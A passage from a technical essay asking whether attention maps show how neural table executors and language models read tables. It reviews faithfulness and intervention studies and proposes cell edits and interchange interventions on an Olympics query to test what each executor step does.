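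A heavily attended item can also count against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the most-attended item and checked whether the network became less confident in its prediction. In 28% to 40% of cases on three datasets, it became more confident, so reading the item as a reason for the prediction would be wrong, even where the item had a large effect. Multiplying each weight by its gradient before choosing the top item cut this to between 2% and 6%.

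### What changes when the input is a table

None of these studies tested a table executor, and Yin and colleagues report no results with shuffled, equal, adversarial or erased field attention. But the design of Neural Enquirer gives some grounds for predicting how it would do on such tests.

#### Separate cells and mixed annotations

The strongest reason to treat a table executor's attention as an explanation is that the executor encodes each cell separately, so its field attention always falls on unmixed vectors, as in the networks that did best in the correlation and erasure tests. The data are also less redundant than ordinary text. A film review may contain dozens of words that support the same verdict, but a random table stores the duration of the Athens Games in one cell, and the other columns give no hint of it. An executor that needs the duration must therefore read that column at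 some step.

Once an executor has read a column, its annotations carry that information to later executors, where it mixes with what they read. If erasing `year` at Executor-3 left an answer unchanged, the network might not have used the years, or it might have stored them in its annotations at an earlier step. Serrano and Smith didn't face this ambiguity, because everything the classifier received in their networks had just passed through the attention layer they altered.

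The correlation test also needs care. With the weights held fixed, the gradient that reaches a cell embedding through step $\ell$ is

$$\tilde\omega^{\ell}(\mathbf{f}_n)\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \mathbf{r}_m^{\ell}} .$$

The second factor is the same for every field in the row, so ranking the fields by the length of this gradient would give the same order as ranking them by attention weight, whatever the Annotator does with the read vector.

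In the earlier example with fields A and B, the next layer ignored the coordinate that held A's values, so only B, with a weight of 0.1, affected the ranking of the rows. Yet the gradient at the cell embeddings would be nine times longer for A. Taking the gradient with respect to the value in the cell avoids this mismatch, because A's value would have no effect. Jain and Wallace took their gradients with respect to the words themselves.

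#### One answer among a hundred cells

The objection about binary classifiers is much weaker here. Executor-5 spreads its probability over 100 cells, so a disturbance that sends it to the wrong row will usually produce a wrong answer. But it effectively chooses among fewer than 100 cells, because it receives the question directly and can often identify the answer's column from it. With the column known but no information about the row, it would still be right about one time in ten, compared with one time in two on a balanced binary task.

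Shuffling attention weights is a less sensitive test on nested queries. A network that ignores the condition "before the Games in Athens" is still right about half the time. Shuffling the weights of the first two executors could therefore leave many answers unchanged, even if the network normally used those steps to run the sub-query.

Question answering on text gives some reason for optimism. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that shuffling attention weights considerably affected answers to questions about CNN articles, and Mohankumar and colleagues found that erasing a few top-ranked words quickly changed the answers of even an ordinary LSTM. But those networks tended to attend to the answer itself, so erasing the top words removed the answer from the text. Erasure in the first four steps of Neural Enquirer would not remove the answer, because Executor-5 reads every cell without using field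 attention and all 100 cells would remain available as answers. A changed answer would therefore reveal more about how the network picked the row.

Rescaling the weights after an erasure can also make it hard to tell why an answer changed. Suppose an executor places 0.98 on `year`, 0.01 on `#_medals` and the remaining 0.01 on eight other fields. Erasing `year` and rescaling would raise `#_medals` from 0.01 to 0.5. If the answer changed, the cause could be the missing years or the extra weight on medal counts. Serrano and Smith rescaled to keep the weighted sum at a size that had occurred in training, which is sensible when many items share the weight but helps little when one field has nearly all of it.

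#### One attention layer and a chain of them

Even Serrano and Smith, who tested some networks with two attention layers, altered weights only in the last layer. In Neural Enquirer, changing Executor-1's weights changes its table annotation, which affects the weights of Executor-2 and every later step. Researchers would have to decide whether to freeze the later weights or let the network recompute them. If they froze them, Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection would apply, because the network might never produce that combination of weights. Recomputing them keeps the network intact, but a changed answer would then reflect both the altered step and its effects on later steps.

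Some evidence suggests that depth makes attention less informative. In Tutek and Šnajder's network, shuffling lowered performance on IMDb by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Liu and colleagues found that top-ranked items more often had the wrong direction of effect in networks with more layers. Both results are only loosely relevant to executors. The extra LSTM layers mix words further before a single attention layer, whereas each executor returns to the original cells. Tutek and Šnajder also describe their result as far from conclusive.

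#### Two comparisons that already exist

Yin and colleagues published a result that resembles an adversarial attention example. Their end-to-end and step-by-step networks both answered Q7 correctly, but the field attention in the first two executors was very different. Both sets of weights came from trained networks, unlike those that Jain and Wallace constructed.

However, Wiegreffe and Pinter required an adversary to match the original across the whole dataset, and the step-by-step network was far more accurate on nested queries. The two networks probably handle the sub-query differently. If so, the difference in their early weights could accurately reflect a difference in procedure.

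Mou and colleagues pretrained a symbolic executor on a neural executor's field attention, which is the closest equivalent to the test with a simple guided network. This pretraining has the same limitation, because attention weights can help a second network without showing how the first one used them.

A table executor would also remove one difficulty that Tutek and Šnajder describe. Each synthetic query comes with its logical form, so if an adversary attended to different fields, researchers could check whether those fields gave another valid way to reach the answer. With a film review, they would have to use their own judgement.

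### Changing attention in language models

The results of 2019 and 2020 mostly concern recurrent networks, which few people would now choose for these tasks. Current language models are transformers, which run many attention computations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how research moved from visualising attention to criticising the visualisations, then to separating plausibility from faithfulness, and finally to intervening on heads. On this view, an attention map can suggest a hypothesis about a model, but establishing which components drive its output requires an intervention.

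Interventions can help determine how far attention can be trusted. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) wanted to identify which earlier tokens influence the text a model generates. Averaging the weights over all heads is unreliable for this, so they removed tokens, measured the effects, and used the results to learn how much each head's weights should count. The calibrated weights did about as well as methods that need many removals for each new text, with much less computation. Attention therefore contained a good deal of information about influence, but extracting it required interventions.

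A direct test of redistributing attention gave mostly negative results. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they suspected help models retain context. They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every such token before the softmax, in all layers and heads. The highest setting of $\delta$ increased the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%.

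If these tokens helped through the attention they receive, predictions over longer distances should have improved. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no reliable effect. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and small losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. The larger LLaMA model seemed to get worse, but that finding rests on two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes processing that happens elsewhere, and that these tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain.

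That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the experiment shows. The shift was small in absolute terms (from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B), and they confirmed it only for tokens five positions apart, whereas the improvements that failed to appear were at much longer distances. They also cite a memory test in which, they say, attention that fades faster with distance did not predict worse recall. But in the comparison they call the strongest, OPT-1.3B both kept more of its attention at long distances and recalled more facts than the smaller LLaMA model, which is what the attention account would predict.

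Treating all heads alike may also hide the ones that matter. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave the model Pythia-410M prompts with varying numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answers. Removing the output of one to twelve selected heads eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect. The same heads mattered for counts not used to select them, and they also influenced a task in ordinary language about which of two claims had more reports behind it. These heads clearly affect the decision, but removing a head's output removes everything it contributes, so the result does not show that its attention weights, plotted over the prompt, would explain what it does.

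The nearest result for tables comes from Dong and colleagues, who inspected a language model's attention before and after a reordering of rows and columns designed to mislead it. In their example, the model initially attended most to the row with the correct answer. After the reordering, attention to the cell that identifies this row fell by more than a factor of four, attention to the correct number fell by more than a factor of three, and cells in unrelated rows received the most attention. This shift is consistent with the model making an error because it read the wrong row. But the reordering changed the model's whole input, so the misplaced attention may be a symptom of the error rather than its cause. Separating the two would require changing the attention without changing the table.

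## Do attention maps show how a large language model reads a table?

A language model receives a table as a single sequence of text. In the common Markdown format, vertical bars (pipes) separate the cells and a line break ends each row. A small table might be written as `name | hobby | score`, then `Alice | Read | 96`, then `Bob | Sing | 94`. The question comes before or after the table in the same sequence.

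A large language model's layers have no assigned steps, and it produces far more attention weights than a table executor. Neural Enquirer has four sets of field weights per query. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, has 16 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 512 sets of weights for every token. A single attention map can show only some of these heads or an average over many.

These weights apply to tokens instead of fields, so a head can attend to Alice's row more than to Bob's, which field attention cannot do. But a token's vector can also include information from other cells, so the weights no longer apply to separate cells. *TILE* (2026) gives the example of a cell that contains only "E.T.", which could be a time zone. If "Spielberg" is in the same row, a language model's attention can add the context that identifies "E.T." as a film. Similarly, *Towards Platonic Representation for Table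 Reasoning* (2026) notes that the number 12 can have different vectors under "Age" and under "Weight". Neural Enquirer's cell embeddings never include information from other cells. In a language model, a cell with a weight near zero can still influence the answer through a neighbour whose vector includes information from it.

Most language models also attend only to earlier tokens, so the vectors of a table's cells can contain information about the question only if the question comes before the table.

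Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* that much interpretability work on table questions only produces justifications after the fact. In the updated version of their survey, they describe two 2026 studies that complement this work by looking inside the models. One follows attention through the layers, and the other investigates how a model finds a single cell.

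### Attention narrows in the middle layers

Wang and colleagues studied attention in 16 models on 2,000 examples from four benchmarks. They averaged the weights over all heads and all generated tokens, then measured how widely each layer spread its attention over the table. Their measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the table's attention that falls on token $j$. Equal attention to 100 tokens gives an entropy of 4.6, and equal attention to five gives 1.6.

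In all 16 models, attention was broad in the early layers, narrowed in the middle layers and widened again towards the end. For the question "which nation won the most gold medals?", attention in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B focused on the column header "Gold" and the cell "China", which was the right answer.

This pattern looks like a comparison of medal counts, but the model could have selected China because it is in the first row of the table. Neural Programmer answered a nearly identical question just by printing the first nation. A comparison would need the other nations' counts at some point, and the two highlighted cells do not include them. It would also have to exclude the bottom row of totals, which has the largest number in the gold column. The model may have selected China before this layer and attended to the cell only to copy the name.

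Wang and colleagues tested the pattern in five models by setting all attention to the table to zero in one quarter of the layers at a time. Masking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. For TAMA, a Llama model fine-tuned on tables, accuracy fell by 58.8 points when the first quarter was masked and 56.3 when the second was, but only 6.5 when the last was. The Qwen models' accuracy fell sharply whichever quarter was masked.

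So the models need access to the table in those layers. Because the mask hid every cell, the experiment doesn't show whether they also need to focus on the relevant ones. A more direct test would mask the most-attended cells and compare the drop in performance with the drop from masking the same number of other cells. The mask may also have stopped the table's tokens from attending to one another. If it did, the early losses could come from badly encoded cells rather than from a failure to scan the table for the answer.

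Wang and colleagues also measured the lengths of the weighted vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done. By this measure, the table contributes most near the final layers. Yet masking the last quarter of the layers hardly affected TAMA, so the size of the contribution was not a reliable guide to which layers its answers depended on. Wang and colleagues interpret the late layers of the Llama models as amplifying information that earlier layers retrieved.

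The link between attention and correct answers also varies between models. For 200 lookup questions, Wang and colleagues checked whether the 20 most-attended cells in layers 10 to 15 included the right answer. When they did, Llama-3.1-8B was correct 65.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2%. They don't report accuracy for the remaining questions, but the errors allow a rough estimate. The right cell was absent from the top 20 in 52.8% of Llama's errors and 74.4% of Qwen's. If the top 20 included the right cell on half the questions for each model, accuracy on the other half would be about 62% for Llama and 16% for Qwen. Attention would then predict Qwen's errors well but Llama's hardly at all, although Llama's accuracy would differ more between the two groups if the top 20 included the right cell on more than half the questions. Twenty cells is also a lenient cutoff, since the medal table has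 only 42 below its header.

Narrower attention also does not always mean better answers. Converting the tables from Markdown to HTML spread attention over more tokens, but accuracy on direct answers changed by only about a point in both models.

Attention measured while a model gives its final answer can fail to show how it read the table. When a model writes out its reasoning first, its accuracy rises, but its middle and late layers attend slightly less to the table during the final answer than when it answers directly. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the written reasoning already contains the relevant values.

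### Attention and human judgements of relevance

*From Table to Cell* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with 1,600 maps that label every cell of a table as relevant or irrelevant to a question. People labelled the first 100 examples, and language models drafted labels for the rest, which people then checked.

The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant cell receives more attention than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Suppose two relevant cells have weights of 0.5 and 0.15, and two irrelevant cells have weights of 0.3 and 0.05. The relevant cell has the larger weight in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random attention would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

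| Model | Direction of attention | AUROC | Variation when rows are reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (149M) | both | 0.569 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B | backwards only | 0.623 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | backwards only | 0.628 | 0.123 |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | both | 0.639 | 0.123 |
| LLaDA-8B | both | 0.677 | 0.074 |

LLaDA and DiffuLLaMA are diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA's attention agreed best with the human-verified labels, especially when fewer than a tenth of the cells were relevant. Even so, an irrelevant cell received more attention than a relevant one in about a third of pairs. ModernBERT's attention was the most stable under reordering and the least aligned with the labels. Attention can easily be stable without matching the labels, because perfectly even attention would never vary and would score 0.5 for alignment.

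AUROC measures plausibility. If a model names the nation in the first row without comparing medals, an attention map that faithfully showed this shortcut would score badly against labels that mark the gold-medal column. A model could also attend to all the right cells and then use them incorrectly. Kwok and colleagues call attention a proxy for whether a step is grounded in the intended cells "rather than a complete causal explanation".

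The proxy is still useful. In their system, TABALIGN, one model plans the steps and names the column each step needs, and Qwen3-VL-8B carries them out. A verifier scores every step by the share of Qwen's table attention that falls on the planned cells:

$$R = \frac{\sum_c a_c m_c}{\sum_c a_c}.$$

Here $a_c$ is the attention to cell $c$, and $m_c$ is 1 for a planned cell and 0 for any other. With Qwen as both planner and reasoner, feedback from this verifier gave an average accuracy of 81.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 77.1% for the best verifier that judged the content of each step. Replacing the planned cells with the human-verified ones raised accuracy to 88.3%.

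As with the attention labels that Mou and colleagues used, better results do not show that the signal describes how the model reaches its answers. The plan also could not explain the final answer in 67% of the episodes that ended in a wrong one, because Qwen gave that answer at the first step and ignored the rest of the plan.

### Finding a cell by counting pipes

*How Do Language Models Understand Tables?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler task and more precise interventions. Each question names a row and a column and asks for the cell where they meet, such as the value of "element" for "director". The researchers generated 500 tables with 4 to 20 rows and 4 to 20 columns. Most of their results come from Qwen3-4B, which answered 90% of the questions correctly.

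Their main method is activation patching. They run the model on two questions that differ only in the row or column requested, copy internal vectors from one run into the other, and measure how far the model's preference shifts from one answer toward the other. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch.

In Qwen3-4B, patching the words of the question had the strongest effect in layers 1 to 16. In layers 17 to 23, patching the target cell had the strongest effect. From layer 24 onwards, patching the question or the table had little effect, while attention heads at the last token passed the value to the output. Zhang and colleagues describe these as three stages: matching the question to the headers, finding the cell's coordinates, and extracting its value.

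#### Strong attention to headers that hardly matters

To study the first stage, Zhang and colleagues looked for heads with strong attention from a row name in the question to the matching row header. They did the same for column names, then removed the top 20 heads of each kind.

Removing the row heads reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 5.2%. Removing the column heads reduced it by only 6.6%, less than the 13.8% drop from removing randomly chosen heads. Heads with the same attention pattern were therefore essential for rows but largely dispensable for columns. A map of the column heads would show the word "element" in the question attending to the header "element", and people would probably conclude that this is how the model finds the column.

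The result for rows also calls for some caution. If the removed heads only identified the row, removing them should mostly produce answers from the right column but the wrong row. Only 29.4% of the model's outputs were of this kind. The heads may have other functions, or setting so many heads' outputs to zero may have disrupted the model more broadly.

#### How the model keeps count

Zhang and colleagues explain the column result by showing that the model numbers the columns. They trained probes, which are linear formulas that predict a token's row or column number from its internal vector. The predicted column number rises steadily along each row and drops back to zero at the line break. The probes can easily predict the column number at the pipes in the early layers, but at the cells only after about layer 15.

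A probe can find information in a vector that the model doesn't use, so Zhang and colleagues also intervened. They swapped columns to move the target cell, then restored the original outputs of selected heads. Restoring heads chosen for tracking column numbers at the pipes had an effect of 0.958, compared with 0.025 for heads chosen for tracking them at the cells.

They also inserted extra text into the row that contained the answer. Accuracy was 72.6% before any change.

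| Inserted text | Before the target column | After the target column |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pipes | 26.2% | 68.8% |
| Random characters of the same length | 66.5% | 68.0% |

Extra pipes before the answer hurt performance far more than the same length of random characters, and pipes after the answer had little effect. This is strong evidence that the model counts pipes, because it could have found the answer by its meaning instead. In the sample table, the "gemstone" column contains words such as "Topaz" and "Ruby", so a model could pick out the gemstone in the right row however many pipes came before it, but Qwen3-4B usually failed to do so.

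In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues computed the average difference between the vectors of neighbouring column headers. Adding this difference to a header's vector pushed the model towards the next column, and adding multiples pushed it further. For a shift of four columns to the right, a vector measured for that distance had an effect of 1.079, and the sum of the vectors for one and three columns had an effect of 1.169. Shifts to the left were weaker, with an effect of 0.367 for four columns.

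#### Two families of models

The same patching in two Llama models had almost no effect at the table's tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama retrieves the value directly from the table at the last token, while Qwen uses the table's tokens to store intermediate results.

Prompt order is another possible explanation. The paper's formal definition puts the table before the question, but its sample prompt puts the question first. If the Llama models received the table first, their cell vectors would be identical for both questions, and swapping them would have no effect. The effects in Qwen are possible only if the question came before the table. If both families received the same order, the difference between them would be real, and models with similar accuracy could need quite different explanations.

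### What a map of attended cells would miss

Suppose a model counts pipes to find Alice's score in the small table at the start. The header `score` comes after the second pipe, so the model takes the value after the second pipe in Alice's row, which is 96. A map of attended cells would highlight "Alice", `score` and 96, but not the pipes, because they aren't part of any cell. The map would look the same for a model that found 96 by matching each value to its header.

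The two procedures give different answers if the row contains an extra pipe, as in `Alice | | Read | 96`. The counting model returns "Read", an error that someone relying on the map would not expect.

Attention to the answer cell also occurs late in this process. Zhang and colleagues found three heads at the last token that attended strongly to the target cell in more than 70% of cases. These heads carry the value to the output after earlier layers have located it. Their weights are good evidence of which value the model copied but poor evidence of how it chose it. The same may be true of the focus on "China" in the medal example.

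The task involves no filters, comparisons of values or maxima. Zhang and colleagues extended it to questions about several rows at once, where removing the same 20 row heads reduced accuracy from 81.8% to 0.4%. But a question about the longest Games before Athens would need operations their account does not cover.

A model can probably assign coordinates without pipes. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model reading ordinary prose stores an index for each entity and each relation, as if they were the rows and columns of a table. Changing the activations that hold these indices changed the model's answers systematically. An attention map would not show the indices.

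### Small models that write SQL

The correct operations are easier to specify when a model writes them out. In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) trained models with 33 million to 1 billion parameters to turn requests into SQL. For "Show employee salaries from highest to lowest", the correct output is `SELECT salary FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC`, which states both the operator and its operand. Unlike a table executor, the model does not sort anything itself. A database runs the query, so the question is how the model produces the query's words.

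Each prompt contains a request and a description of the table's columns. In an early test, Harrasse and colleagues changed names in one or the other and found that the smallest model used a shortcut on the simplest queries. It took the table name from the description and the column names from the request, and didn't need to match the two because they used identical names. The researchers then concentrated on versions with synonyms, such as "earnings" for `salary`, which require the model to match the request to the description.

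To find the parts responsible, they used a quick approximation to activation patching. For each connection in the network, it estimates the change in the output as

$$\Delta L = (e_d - e_c)\cdot\nabla_e L ,$$

where $e_c$ is the connection's value for the original prompt, $e_d$ is its value for a corrupted prompt, and $L$ is the output score. They kept the attention heads linked to the most important connections and removed all the others. Researchers call such a working subset a circuit.

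Using 14 of its 32 heads, the smallest model recovered 85.4% accuracy on simple queries. Using 18 heads, a version trained on harder queries recovered 78.3% on queries with functions such as counts and averages. These heads are sufficient for much of the task, but they are about half of the model's heads, and the test does not identify separate heads for choosing `ORDER BY` and choosing `salary`.

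In the larger models, keeping only the selected heads recovered just 5% to 10%. Many of the important connections ran through the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector after attention has gathered information into it. An attention map doesn't show what these layers do, just as it doesn't show what the Annotator does in a table executor. In the half-billion-parameter model, Harrasse and colleagues had to keep 14 of the 24 layers whole to recover 71.6%.

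They also searched for circuits with sparse autoencoders, which break internal vectors into features that are easier to interpret. In the first layer of the smallest model, the two methods agreed on 87.5% of the heads for simple queries, against 52.6% for a random selection. Agreement on the same simple queries was 70% for the version trained on harder queries, slightly below the random figure of 74.9%. The effects of patching also varied considerably between prompts of the same type, so a circuit found by averaging over many prompts may not describe how the model produced any particular query.

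## What experiment would show that an executor performs the step its map suggests?

To show that an executor performs a particular step, researchers would have to change something the step uses and predict the new answer in advance. The predictions in the test proposed below come from the network's design, not from a trained copy.

The query is Q7, "Which country hosted the longest game before the game in Athens?" The claim to test is that Executor-1 finds the Athens row, Executor-2 retrieves its year, Executor-3 keeps the rows with earlier years, Executor-4 finds the longest duration, and Executor-5 returns the country. The figures in this table are made up.

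| `host_city` | `host_country` | `year` | `#_duration` | `#_medals` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | South Korea | 1988 | 25 | 1,900 |
| Atlanta | United States | 1996 | 32 | 2,200 |
| Sydney | Australia | 2000 | 36 | 2,000 |
| Athens | Greece | 2004 | 28 | 1,500 |
| London | United Kingdom | 2012 | 38 | 2,300 |

The correct answer is Australia. A real test would need ten rows and ten fields, as in training, but five of each are enough to work out the predictions.

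The main alternative is a network that gives higher scores to longer and earlier Games without locating Athens. It might score each row by its duration minus half a day for every year after 1988. Sydney would get 30, Atlanta 28, London 26, Seoul 25 and Athens 20, so this network would also output Australia.

### Editing one cell at a time

The simplest intervention is to edit the table and run the network again.

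| Edit | Answer if the network follows the steps | Answer if it scores rows |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney's medals from 2,000 to 900 | Australia | Australia |
| Sydney's duration from 36 to 30 | United States | United States |
| London's duration from 38 to 44 | Australia | United Kingdom |
| Names "Athens" and "Sydney" exchanged | United States | Australia |
| Athens's year to 1998 | United States | Australia |
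| Athens's year to 1990 | South Korea | Australia |
| Athens's year to 2016 | United Kingdom | Australia |

A network that ignored the words "before the game in Athens" would answer United Kingdom every time, including on the unedited table.

The medals edit changes a field that should receive no attention. If the field's weight is practically zero at every step, as in the step-by-step map, the equations already guarantee that the edit won't change which country the executor picks. The edit is more informative for the end-to-end network, whose scattered early weights could pass on medal counts.

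Lowering Sydney's duration, a field the network attends to, should change the answer under both accounts, so that result would show only that the network uses durations. Raising London's duration is a better test because the network reads that cell even though it should not affect the answer. London hosted after Athens, so a working filter would exclude it however long its Games lasted.

The edits to Athens's year matter most. In the scoring network, that year affects only the score of the Athens row, so changing it could make the answer Greece or leave it unchanged, but could never change it from Australia to South Korea. A network that answered correctly after all three changes would almost certainly be finding the named city's year and using it as a limit. Some edits, such as changing Athens's year to 2006, should leave the correct answer unchanged, to check that the network doesn't change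 its answer whenever that cell changes.

Pasupat and Liang also used altered tables, but they resampled whole columns and needed crowd workers to supply the new answers. On the synthetic task, a program can compute the correct answer after every edit, and changing only one cell makes it clear what caused a new answer.

Edited tables also meet the validity requirement, which many interventions fail. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, say that a faithful explanation must predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance ("agreement"), and that the interventions must belong to a family that the model's training covered ("validity"). If training didn't cover them, the result may reflect how the model handles strange inputs instead of how it normally works.

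Because the synthetic tables contain random values, a table with Athens in 1990 is no more unusual for the network than one with Athens in 2004. The edit to `host_city` swaps two names instead of deleting one because the new value must be one that the field could contain in training, and Athens must stay in the table.

Table edits can show that the network uses Athens's year, but they cannot show which executor retrieves it, because a network that did the whole sub-query in Executor-1 would give the same answers as one that divided it between Executors 1 and 2. Testing whether the executors perform separate steps requires changes inside the network.

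### Removing the small weights

Suppose Executor-4 puts 0.9 of its weight on `#_duration`, 0.08 on `year` and the rest elsewhere. If Executor-3 has already filtered the rows, the small weight on `year` should be unnecessary, and setting it to zero should leave the answer at Australia. If Executor-4 instead computes the score from both fields, setting that weight to zero would remove the penalty for later years, and London would win with 38 days.

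An unchanged answer would be weaker evidence than a changed one, because the scoring network could have stored the years in its row annotations at an earlier step. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a similar problem with removing attention heads. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both would have a large effect.

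Setting a weight to zero can also disturb the network for an irrelevant reason. The embeddings in a column may share a large constant part that the Annotator relies on. Madsen and colleagues criticise using zero vectors to represent missing information because models usually have not been trained with them. One alternative in research on attention heads is to substitute an average value.

An even gentler substitute for an executor is to give every row the embedding of the same real year, say 2000. Executor-4 would keep its weight of 0.08 on `year`. The shared part would remain, but the differences between rows would disappear. The scoring network would then subtract 6 from every row and still switch to London. The year 2000 appeared in the training data, though probably not in every row of a table.

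Removing a whole column from the table would be a larger change. Yin and colleagues trained one version of the network on tables with only five of the ten fields. It answered 77.7% of questions correctly when tested on tables with all ten fields and questions that combined fields in new ways. Removing a column would give that version a table more like those it was trained on, but its training included no nested queries.

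### Changing the operator but not the field

Replacing "longest" with "shortest" in the question should change the answer to South Korea, because Seoul's 25 days are the fewest before Athens. The attended fields should stay the same, and freezing all the field weights at their values from the "longest" run would ensure that they do. If the answer still changed to South Korea, the executor must have switched operators outside those weights.

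The scoring network could also pass this test by favouring short, early Games. The test is meant to locate the operator. Each executor receives the question separately, so the researchers could give the "shortest" version to one component at a time. If Executor-4 chooses between the maximum and the minimum, giving the new question to its Annotator alone should change the answer to South Korea. If Executor-4 stores both values and Executor-5 chooses between them, the answer should change only when Executor-5 receives the new question.

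These mixed runs are less reliable than table edits because every training example gave all executors the same question. A failure could mean that the operator is elsewhere or that the mixture disrupted the network's computation.

### Swapping annotations between runs

The most direct test of a step is an interchange intervention, which replaces the step's stored result with the result from another run. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to compare a network with an algorithm, and illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at some location, and then adds $z$.

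For the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researchers run it on (4, 5, 6), copy the vector at the suspected location, and insert it into the first run. If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the first run now has 4 + 5 = 9 in place of 1 + 2 = 3 and should output 9 + 3 = 12.

When such predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means the network's internal states can stand in for the algorithm's variables, and changing either has the same effect on the output. Activation patching, which Zhang and colleagues used on language models, copies vectors in the same way, but this experiment also uses an algorithm to predict the output after each copy.

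In the Athens query, the variable of interest is the year $Y$ of the named city. The claim puts it in the table annotation $\mathbf{g}^2$ after Executor-2. If $b$ is the Athens run, $s$ is the source of the copied value, $A$ is the algorithm and $N$ is the network, the test is whether

$$A_{Y \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{\mathbf{g}^2 \leftarrow s}(b).$$

Four swaps would cover the early steps and the filter. In each, the researchers copy one part of the source run into the Athens run, leave that step's other stored results unchanged, and then run the later executors.

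| Copied into the Athens run | Source run | Answer if the claim is right | Answer under a rival account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row annotations after Executor-1 | Question names Sydney | United States | Australia, if Executor-1 already put the year in the table annotation |
| Table annotation after Executor-1 | Question names Sydney | Australia | United States, if Executor-1 did the whole sub-query |
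| Table annotation after Executor-2 | Question names Sydney, and the table gives Sydney's year as 1990 | South Korea | United States, if the annotation holds the city's name; Australia, if later executors look up Athens again |
| London's row annotation after Executor-3 | Athens's year is 2016 | United Kingdom | Australia, if Executor-3 only copied the years |

The source run in the third swap uses a table edited so that the city's name and its year give different answers. If the copied annotation contains 1990, only Seoul qualifies. If it contains the name "Sydney" and a later executor looks up the year, that executor will get 2000 from the original table, and the answer will be the United States.

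The fourth swap tests the filter. London's cells are identical in both runs, but in the source run London hosted before Athens. If Executor-3 marks the rows that pass the filter, the copied annotation should mark London as included, and its 38 days should be selected. If Executor-3 only copies each row's year, London's annotation contains 2012 in both runs, so Executor-4 would compare it with 2004 and still reject London.

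#### Counting the swaps that matter

Many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, and they would make the results look too good. Suppose two cities in a ten-row table have $k$ and $k'$ earlier Games, with $k$ at least 1 and smaller than $k'$. The longest of the $k'$ Games is also among the first $k$ with probability $k/k'$. Averaged over the 36 possible pairs, the chance that both cities have the same correct answer is

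$$\frac{1}{36}\sum_{k'=2}^{9}\sum_{k=1}^{k'-1}\frac{k}{k'} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

So if a swap had no effect on a network that answered correctly, the result would still agree with the algorithm half the time. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by concentrating on "impactful" pairs, for which the swap changes the algorithm's output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures approximate matches with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. For the Athens test, this share should cover only impactful pairs. The second swap in the table should be counted separately because the claim predicts no change there.

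A perfect match is unlikely in practice. Geiger and colleagues tested a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, using all one million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples. For each step of the logical algorithm, they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap worked. For almost every step, this set was sizeable in BERT but much smaller in a recurrent network that did poorly on the task. Using probes, they detected the relevant information at nearly every location they examined, but swaps showed that the model used it in the expected way at only a few of those locations.

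### States that training never produced

A swapped annotation may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention do this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. For example, suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

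This problem can arise in Neural Enquirer if researchers replace only the table annotation. Pooling normally ensures that no row annotation exceeds the table annotation at any position. After the replacement, a row might contain 0.7 where the table annotation, which should hold the maximum, contains 0.5.

A state unlike natural ones is not always harmful, since the difference may not affect later layers. But it can also produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which an intervention changes the classification from B to A, as predicted. In one of the circuit's two cases, the whole effect comes from a unit that is inactive for every natural input, so the intervention seems to confirm a mechanism that the circuit does not use. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far altered states are from natural ones and repeating interventions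 in different contexts.

A better source run can reduce the problem. The researchers could ask the same question about Athens on a copy of the table with Athens's year changed to 1998, then copy all the row annotations and the table annotation after Executor-2 into the original run. The copied state would come from a natural run with the same question, and would conflict with the original table only on Athens's year, which the table gives as 2004. If later executors use the stored year, the answer should change to the United States. If they look the year up again, it should stay Australia. This version is safer but less specific, because it does not show whether the row annotations or the table annotation carried the year.

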